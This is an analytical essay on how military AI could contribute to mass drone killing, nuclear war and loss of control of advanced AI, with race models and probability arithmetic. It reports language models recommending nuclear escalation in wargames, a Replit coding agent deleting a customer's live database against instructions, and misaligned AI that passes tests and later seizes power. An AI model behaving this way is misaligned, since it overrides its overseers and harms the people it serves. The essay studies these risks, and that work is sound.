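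The scoring also rewarded escalation. A player gained territory by choosing a more severe action than its opponent, and enough territory won the game. Until a player used a tactical nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities counted for no more than a lesser nuclear threat. A war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose strategic nuclear war on the same turn. Some prompts were also leading. In one scenario, Payne told the models that success required "decisive nuclear action". It is hard to say how much of the 95% would remain if players who used nuclear weapons faced consequences as severe as those in the real world.

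That figure also depends on counting whole games, because a model can avoid nuclear weapons on most turns and still use them in most games. According to the LessWrong post's reading of Payne's results, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or a higher level of escalation in at most 11% of its actions. An average game lasted about 16 turns. If turns were independent, an 11% chance per turn would mean a 1 − 0.89¹⁶, or roughly 85%, chance of nuclear use at least once in a game.

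In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which country the model was advising and how much pressure the text described. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

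Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the contrast with Payne's results is probably due more to the set-up than to the choice of models. But even a low rate per answer adds up over a long crisis. At 2% per turn, the chance of at least one recommendation of nuclear use in 16 turns would be about 28%.

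How much the answers vary between runs may matter more to a military staff than the averages. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The combined rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect the two states' real doctrines. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* used only English, but *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examined prompts in other languages and found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

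### From a model's choice to a leader's

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about language models but very little about people. A wargame is useful because human players bring their experience, fears and habits to it and can explain themselves afterwards. Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because the classic books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts.

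Their objection is correct about forecasting, because Payne's 95% can't be converted into a probability of war. For a language model to cause a nuclear war by giving bad advice, it must recommend escalation, staff must pass the recommendation on, and a leader must accept it. The simulations test only whether the model recommends escalation. Human comparisons are also scarce. Jensen and colleagues describe one by Lamparth and others, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, but that game had no nuclear options.

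The simulations are better evidence about the AI advisers themselves. An adviser is poorly suited to a nuclear crisis if it changes its answer when asked again or becomes far more aggressive as a deadline approaches, and officials can test for both faults before they install it. GPT-5.2's games without a deadline suggest that testing a model only in calm conditions would miss the aggression.

### The case that people will keep control

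The AI Frontiers commentary argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch. The decision is political and may be the most important of a leader's life, and leaders rarely lack confidence in their own judgement. Dictators are even less inclined to share power. In China, the head of the Communist Party has authority over nuclear weapons as chairman of the Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Armed forces also have less use for AI for nuclear strikes than in conventional war, since most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance.

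This is a strong argument against the first of the six ways, but it does little to weaken the others. The commentary goes on to argue that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. There may even be some incentive to delegate. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less control over it.

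US law also favours human control. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Those safeguards include the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. However, "should" is weaker than a ban, and the section is officially titled a "Sense of Congress", according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, an archive of AI law. The provision also allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop it. The law therefore lets AI shape what the president knows when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

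In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Sullivan said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. China's summary of the meeting echoed the point, according to the newspaper Dawn. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that officials from both countries returned to talks on AI in May 2026. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some commitment to human control, all except Israel and North Korea. These commitments are worth having, particularly as a barrier to another system like Perimeter. Like Section 1638, however, they cover the decision to launch but not warning or advice.

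Better warning could make war less likely. AI that recognises sunlight on clouds would have spared Petrov his decision, and faster analysis gives leaders more time to decide. The effect on total risk depends on how people respond. In a hypothetical example, a country has ten serious false alarms a year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching after each, so the yearly risk of a mistaken launch is about 1 in 1,000. If AI cuts the alarms to one a year, but officers trust the new system so much that the chance of launching after an alarm rises to 1 in 500, the yearly risk doubles. If their trust stays the same, the risk falls by nine-tenths. A more accurate system can therefore be either safer or more dangerous, and a defence ministry would need to test how its officers respond to the system as well as the software itself.

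Uncrewed weapons may also calm a crisis, because a government that loses a machine has no deaths to avenge. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off retaliatory strikes, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This fits the view of Aguirre's critic that incidents with fewer deaths are less likely to escalate, but it is only one case, and Trump may have had other reasons. Governments may, however, send drones on missions they would consider too risky for a pilot, which leads to more incidents even if each is less dangerous. The calming effect should be weakest when the lost machine was guarding or tracking nuclear forces, because its loss could look like preparation for a first strike.

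### What this pathway needs

AI could cause an accidental or mistaken nuclear war only during a crisis in which a nuclear attack is believable. It must add a false signal, hide a true one, or leave people too little time to tell true signals from false ones. Someone with the authority to launch must then act on the error before anyone corrects it, which is much more likely if their country's nuclear forces cannot survive an attack. For a deliberate first strike, one side must believe that AI has found nearly all of the other's weapons, or fear that the other side believes AI has found nearly all of theirs. Either kind of war becomes a catastrophe only if the exchange grows large enough to kill many millions of people, directly or through famine.

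Neither version requires advanced AI or a single autonomous weapon, and the weapons that do the killing are decades old. Because nuclear war was possible without AI, only part of the risk belongs to this pathway:

added risk = P(nuclear catastrophe with military AI) − P(nuclear catastrophe without it).

Better warning, and losing uncrewed systems rather than crewed ones, could make this difference negative. The six ways are reasons to expect it to be positive, at least for states with vulnerable forces and little time to decide, but nobody has measured it.

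## Military competition and loss of control of advanced AI

This pathway depends on advanced AI that developers are still trying to build, whereas nuclear weapons and drones already exist. Someone must first build a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's interests. The people in charge must then fail to notice or correct the problem, and the system must gain enough power that nobody can stop it. Military competition could make each step more likely. Rivalry may push developers to skimp on safety, secrecy may hide warning signs, and automating forces could give a misaligned system control of weapons.

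### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety competing developers would give up to finish first. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

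A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also runs an extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

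s = μ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, every team chooses total safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
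|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams makes every case safer. More information increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the most dangerous race is a close one between enemies.

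Military competition would enter this model mainly through e, which represents how bad each team thinks it would be for a rival to win. A company that loses a commercial race can still sell something, but a general may see a hostile state's success as close to a disaster. Governments could also add teams by starting their own projects, or reduce the number by merging several companies into one national project, which would usually lower the risk.

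The percentages are not useful as forecasts. The model assumes that the first AI determines the outcome, that every team judges the danger correctly, and that safety work always slows a team down. The last assumption fails if the safer system also works better. The model also leaves out treaties, inspections, and teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The effect of enmity is still plausible, and only a large change in the assumptions would reverse it.

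### How fast the race is moving

A faster race leaves less time to find and fix faults. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose, working without human researchers, over a team of the world's best humans working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would make it advanced AI. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, so they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

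Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by the independent evaluator METR. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, from about 15 points a year to about 29. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of that.

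Other people have also revised their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

The forecasts make this pathway more urgent, but they are poor evidence that military rivalry is driving it. Anthropic kept up its faster pace while the Pentagon was moving its work to other suppliers, so commercial competition seems to be enough to sustain that pace.

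It is less clear whether governments are also racing. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the same thing as advanced AI. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued in *Against racing to AGI* that no real race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. They also cited work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI.

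In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Horowitz, who helped run Pentagon policy on new technology under Biden, sees more continuity than change (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). A military can adopt existing models quickly without trying to be the first to build advanced AI, so the memo doesn't settle whether the United States is trying to be first.

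### Should a careful country race?

People who favour racing argue that whoever controls AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this argument as a game between two countries. A country's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, but both countries would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

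Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because they think racing increases several kinds of catastrophic risk. They list takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that works as intended, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving the technical alignment problem would remove only the takeover risk. Reducing the others also requires laws, agreements and institutions, which a government can't develop faster at will.

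They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate. A rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

Even with these payoffs, racing never does worse than holding back. It yields the same 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Suppose the rival races with probability a if the country races, and with probability b if the country holds back. Racing yields 3 − 2a on average and holding back yields 3 − 3b, so restraint is better when b is less than two-thirds of a. The exact fraction means little, because they intend the payoffs only as a ranking. They add that extinction may be much worse than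 a rival's victory, which would strengthen the case for restraint. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

A careless rival makes restraint look worse. In an invented example, a careful country's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 30% chance. If the careful country holds back, it finishes first 40% of the time, and the overall risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. If it races, its own risk rises to 15% but it finishes first 70% of the time, so the overall risk falls to 19.5%. However, if the rival responds by taking fewer precautions and its own risk reaches 40%, the overall risk rises to 22.5%, slightly higher than if the careful country had held back.

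The race model also offers some support for staying ahead, since a leader with a long lead can take more precautions. But a lead is hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the security of AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would stop the most capable states. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the model itself.

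Another argument for speed is that safety researchers need powerful systems to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have only half as long with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

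Restraint makes the most sense when a rival can see it and has reason to copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore want agreements that countries can verify and enforce, though they admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. Their case for restraint is much weaker against a rival that would race regardless.

### Automated forces as a source of power

A misaligned AI in a data centre could hack, bribe or persuade, but it would probably eventually need people to act for it, and any of them might refuse or raise the alarm. Automated armed forces would remove part of this obstacle because they obey whoever controls their software.

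They would do the same for a small group of people planning a coup, as a commenter on Bogosian's post warned. The AI could be perfectly obedient, so better alignment wouldn't prevent the disaster. If the group's rule became permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe, just as a permanent loss of control could.

Today's forces would be of limited use to either. People still steer most of Ukraine's drones, and people charge, arm, move and repair them. The danger grows as armies automate those jobs too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe to argue that military strength depends mainly on the quantity of weapons, and that slow progress in robotics may prevent AI from producing them quickly. This makes it harder for an AI to build an army from nothing, but makes an existing automated army more valuable to it. They also suggest that AI systems that must prevail over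 a powerful adversary have strong incentives to seek power, and that their designers have reasons to encourage this.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon bears most directly on this mechanism. US agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive refused in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the best current models were not reliable enough to run them and would need proper oversight. He worried about errors and poor judgement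 and did not mention an AI takeover, but keeping these models out of autonomous weapons would also deny a misaligned model direct control of them.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label affects only customers who use Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to Amodei (*Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). Hegseth had made two designations under different laws. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled one illegal, finding that the government wanted to make a public example of the company (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model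 might shut down unexpectedly and ruin an operation.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). By then the case mattered less to the Pentagon, whose chief technology officer had said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers. A single company's refusal can delay the use of advanced models in autonomous weapons but probably can't prevent it.

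The dispute also raised the question of who should be able to shut down a military AI system. NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in military use without the government's approval. If a model began to misbehave, the people who understand it best could not legally shut it down on their own. But if the company could shut it down, a few employees, a hacker or a misaligned AI could use that ability to disable a country's forces. Nguyen and Horowitz report that the memo requires military AI to be controllable when it drifts. Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, takes this to mean that the government must be able to cut a system off as soon as it goes wrong. If the government can do that, removing the company's ability to act alone may not matter much.

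### Secrecy and the habit of checking

People can correct a failing AI only if somebody notices the failure and is free to report it. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Lemkin described the incident publicly, and Replit's chief executive apologised and announced new safeguards. If the customer had been a military unit, the incident might have stayed classified, and other developers would then have learned nothing from it.

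An AI race gives companies and governments a reason to keep secrets, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this conflicts with the openness that public accountability needs. Some of this secrecy exists without military involvement. For example, METR concluded that growth in computing power could not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but 凤凰网 notes that the public version of METR's report omits the specific evidence.

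Secrecy has benefits too. It makes AI models harder to steal, and in the race model, teams behave most safely when they know nothing about one another's capabilities. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. A sensible compromise would be to protect the AI models and training methods while giving outside inspectors full details of failures.

US policy has moved testing closer to the military. The Biden administration sent leading models to a civilian standards agency for voluntary tests. NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for the results. Nguyen points to plans for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range. Horowitz approves of the emphasis on human accountability, but warns that it works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. According to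 ABC News, government lawyers said at a hearing in July that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. If that is right, it is hard to be confident in the Pentagon's own testing.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use. Constantin observes that a European company that refused a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract.

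The Anthropic dispute may also weaken oversight by giving suppliers a reason to keep quiet about dangerous faults. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, its competitor. This doesn't show that OpenAI accepted weaker safeguards, but any supplier can see that it may lose a large customer if it disagrees publicly with the Pentagon. That risk remains even if the appeals court is right that the designation was not retaliation.

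The claim about lost habits has less support. Officers who approve hundreds of AI-recommended targets a day may stop asking how the software chose them, and might bring the same attitude to more capable systems, but nobody has shown that they would.

Armed forces also have good reasons to want AI they can control, since a weapon that fails to follow orders endangers its owner. NSPM-11 calls for systems that are reliable, hold up in unexpected conditions and follow the commander's intent. To meet these requirements, the Pentagon could fund safety research that companies neglect. This is probably the best reason to think military involvement could reduce the risk.

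How much reliability research would help depends on the kind of failure. Testing can catch a model that confuses a bus with a tank, but a misaligned model that behaved well until it had real power would pass the tests. A model that follows its commander's intent perfectly is also what a small group planning a coup would want. Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research, but that the Pentagon did not accept.

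### How much of this risk is military

For this pathway to end in catastrophe, someone must build advanced AI and either fail to align it or keep it loyal to a small group. The people who could intervene must find out too late or be unable to act. The AI or the group must then gain enough power to hold out against everyone else. Military AI contributes only if rivalry reduces the effort put into safety, secrecy delays discovery of the problem, or automated forces supply some of the power.

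Loss of control could happen without any of those contributions. Companies can rush and hide their mistakes for commercial reasons, and an AI could gain power through money, hacking or persuasion. As with nuclear war, this pathway includes only the difference that military AI makes to the risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how the contributions combine. Suppose that, without military involvement, advanced AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned, a 50% chance of then escaping notice until it is too late, and a 20% chance of then gaining enough power. The risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2%. If rivalry raises the chance of misalignment to 24%, secrecy raises the chance of escaping notice to 55%, and automated forces raise the chance of gaining enough power to 30%, the risk is about 4%. Separately, these changes would add 0.4, 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points, or 1.6 in total. Together they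 add almost 2, because each one increases the effect of the others. Military involvement would then account for about half of the risk, and the original 2% would remain even if every military gave up AI.

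## What the pathways share, and what makes them partly independent

Hostility between great powers makes nuclear war, loss of control of AI and mass killing with drones more likely. But even excellent defences against drones don't protect a city from a misaligned AI. The pathways are therefore partly independent, though people use "independent" in three different ways.

Arguments are independent when one can fail and the others still stand. Mechanisms are independent when blocking one leaves the others working. Events are statistically independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other, which is equivalent to

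P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

Suppose someone offers three independent arguments that military AI is dangerous, each with a 30% chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. That is a good reason to take the subject seriously, but it is not a 66% chance of catastrophe, because a sound argument may establish only a small risk.

### Why none of the three implies another

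Aguirre's arguments are largely independent. If small drones were too expensive for a massacre, he could still be right that fast exchanges between machines might lead to nuclear war. But the two mechanisms overlap, because both depend on weapons that attack without a human order. A ban on such weapons that every state obeyed would prevent both the drone massacre and the clash between robot boats.

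The arguments for the drone massacre and for a false missile warning like the one in 1983 are independent, since the price of a drone has no bearing on whether a satellite mistakes sunlight for a missile launch. The mechanisms are independent too. Interceptors over a city would stop drones but would not prevent a false warning, and a better satellite would not stop drones. But the events are not statistically independent, because both are more likely when the great powers are hostile. News of one would therefore be a reason to think the other more likely.

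Two pathways can also have independent mechanisms even when the arguments for them share an assumption. The arguments that officers will act on a false warning and that nobody will notice a misaligned AI in time both depend on the assumption that people stop checking machines they trust. If Horowitz is right that experience reduces automation bias, both arguments become weaker. But a second sensor that exposes a false warning would not help anyone detect a misaligned AI.

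Finally, events can be statistically independent by coincidence, even if they share a cause and the arguments for them share a premise. In the following invented example, the four situations are equally likely. Hostility raises both risks, and spending on drones leaves less money for advanced AI.

| Situation | Mass attack | Loss of control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, money goes to drones | 5% | 3% | 0.15% |
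| Hostile, money goes to advanced AI | 3% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Calm, money goes to drones | 3% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Calm, money goes to advanced AI | 1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Average | 3% | 3% | 0.09% |

The average chance that both events occur is exactly 3% × 3%, so they are statistically independent. But lasting calm would cut each risk from 3% to 2%, and if hostility did not make states more reckless, the argument for each risk would be weaker.

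### Which causes are shared

The table shows how six causes affect each pathway. "Either way" means there are reasons to expect an increase and reasons to expect a decrease.

| Cause | Mass killing | Nuclear war | Loss of control | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power hostility | Raises it: more reason to build and use a drone arsenal | Raises it: more crises, and false alarms look more credible | Raises it: less effort on safety | Yes, by all three |
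| Pressure for speed | Raises it: armies remove the human operator | Raises it: less time to check a warning | Raises it: less time to test models | Yes, by all three |
| Unreliable models | Either way: more accidents, but less effective weapons | Raises it: false warnings and bad advice | Raises it: faults that nobody catches | Yes, but not always in the same direction |
| Cheap drones | Raises it: the pathway needs them | Raises it a little: incidents, and tracking of submarines | Raises it a little: weapons that an AI could take over | Mostly mass killing |
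| High nuclear alert | Little effect | Either way: accidental launch is easier, deterrence may be stronger | Little effect | No |
| Arrival of advanced AI | Either way: better swarms, but larger dangers may come first | Either way: better tracking of hidden forces, but also better warning | Raises it: the pathway needs it | Yes, but only loss of control requires it |

Hostility between the great powers is the strongest candidate for a shared cause. *Great power conflict*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, asks readers to imagine a "tension metre" that measures it. A reading that stayed high for decades would be reason to worry more about several dangers at once, even if the powers never fought. The main evidence is the Cold War, when the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons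 after signing the 1972 convention against them.

Tension also changes how leaders interpret accidents. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because its pilot made a navigation error near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The U-2 got away before the fighters met, but Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation. Without the crisis, he might have accepted sooner that the pilot was lost.

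Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, express this effect in an equation. A state may start a nuclear war deliberately because of some threat, or fire because it wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack. The yearly rate of nuclear war is therefore

The combined rate for the two pathways is (rate of serious threats × chance that one leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that one leads to a launch).

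High tension raises all four terms. If it doubled each of them, the rate of nuclear war would quadruple, because each product contains two of the terms. Tension can therefore affect the total much more than it affects any single step.

It is uncertain how much of the danger comes from this one cause. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* calls competition over technology between great powers a "root driver" of catastrophic risk. It traces seven effects, which raise the risk of war or accidents or spread dangerous technologies. It concludes that fiercer competition probably makes catastrophe more likely through most of these effects, but that their size is very uncertain and some could reduce the risk. For instance, hostile states may spend more on defences against drones and hackers.

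The rows of the table also affect one another. Hostility is one source of the pressure for speed, so counting the full effect of both would count some of the danger twice. But companies also rush for commercial reasons. Founders Pledge writes that AI tools have already let the Israeli military identify and strike targets in Gaza hundreds of times faster than before.

Models tend to be unreliable in situations that differ from their training, and war produces many of those. Aguirre makes this point about weapons and 80,000 Hours makes it about nuclear command. But a drone that often fails to recognise people is a poor tool for genocide, so better image recognition could make a deliberate massacre easier while making a false missile warning less likely. A factor that raises one risk while lowering another makes the two catastrophes less likely to happen together. It would be worse if armed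 forces used the same model for weapons, warning and planning, because one fault could then appear in all three, which engineers call common-cause failure.

Nuclear alert levels are the clearest case of a cause that belongs to one pathway. Baum and colleagues note that forces ready to launch at short notice probably deter an attack better, but are also more likely to launch by accident. The best alert level depends on whether deliberate or accidental war is more likely. The choice of alert level would not change the price of drones or the difficulty of aligning an advanced AI.

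Some critics object to starting with a list of separate pathways. In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Deogin (2022) criticizes effective altruists for treating the great risks as "quasi-independent" and trying to tackle the biggest one. Deogin distinguishes hazards from vulnerabilities and exposures. For a person with a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. Researchers who study only hazards will overlook vulnerabilities that make many hazards worse.

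Most of the causes in the table are indeed sources of danger, and the table leaves out a government's ability to cope. A government that cannot get accurate information in a crisis is badly placed to deal with drones, a false alarm or an AI that misbehaves. But the model can include this weakness as another shared cause, and the pathways still have to be separate to show which ones it affects. Deogin's other claim, that cascades through a complex world are inherently unpredictable, is a more serious objection. If it is true, the numbers in any such model deserve much less trust than the list of causes.

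### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of mass killing, nuclear war and loss of control over some period. If the three events are independent, the chance that none happens is the product of the chances that each fails to happen. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

The formula requires the product rule to hold for all three events together as well as for each pair. Independence within each pair does not guarantee this. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. Any two of these events are independent, but if both coins land heads, they are certain to match.

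If nobody knows how the events depend on one another, the three probabilities still set limits on the total:

largest of p₁, p₂, p₃ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃.

The probability that at least one of the events happens can't be smaller than the largest single probability. It also can't exceed the sum of the probabilities, because the sum counts every case at least once. As with the three 1% risks in the first section, the total is lowest when the events overlap as much as possible and highest when no two can happen together. The upper limit can be too low if the estimates leave out cases in which one pathway helps to cause another.

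Adding the probabilities of separate events can also give an impossible total of more than 100% when the figures are large. According to Founders Pledge, the forecasting site Metaculus gives a 75% chance that autonomous drones will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. These figures add up to about 108%, but the chance of at least one of the events is between 75% and 100%, and about 83% if they are independent. Neither event would necessarily be a global catastrophe, but either could be a step towards one.

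### Conditional independence

The limits can be far apart, so it helps to know why events tend to occur together. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed an answer in a book published in 1956, after his death. If two events happen together more often than chance would suggest, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Once that cause is taken into account, the events become independent:

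P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).

The same must hold when C is absent. A and B are then conditionally independent given C.

His example is a theatre troupe whose two leading actors usually eat together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the restaurant serves tainted food on 10% of nights, and each actor then has an 80% chance of falling ill. On other nights the chance is 10%, so each actor is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the true figure is 7.3%. Neither actor infects the other. Once we know whether the food was tainted, one actor's illness provides no further information about the other's.

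Great-power hostility can be a common cause of the three catastrophes, like the tainted food. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.3 probability that hostility prevails over the next decade, and that the catastrophes are conditionally independent given whether it does.

| Probability in the decade | Under hostility | Otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass attack | 1% | 0.2% | 0.44% |
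| Nuclear war | 6% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Loss of control | 8% | 3% | 4.5% |
| At least one | 14.38% | 4.16% | 7.23% |

The average for nuclear war is 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.5%, and the other averages work the same way. Under hostility, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99 × 0.94 × 0.92 = 14.38%. Without hostility, it is 1 − 0.998 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 4.16%. Weighting these by 0.3 and 0.7 gives an overall chance of 7.23%.

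An analyst who had only the averages and assumed independence would calculate 1 − 0.9956 × 0.975 × 0.955 = 7.30%. The true total is 0.07 percentage points lower because hostility concentrates the catastrophes in the same decades, which leaves slightly more decades with none. This difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. Without the common-cause model, the analyst could say only that the total lies between 4.5% and 7.44%.

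### What the common cause changes

The assumption of independence is much less accurate for joint disasters. It gives a 2.5% × 4.5% = 0.11% chance that nuclear war and loss of control would both occur. In the common-cause model, the chance is 0.3 × 6% × 8% + 0.7 × 1% × 3% = 0.17%, about 50% higher. The chance of all three catastrophes triples, from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 67,000. These chances are still small, but they matter for recovery planning because a plan that works after one catastrophe may fail after two.

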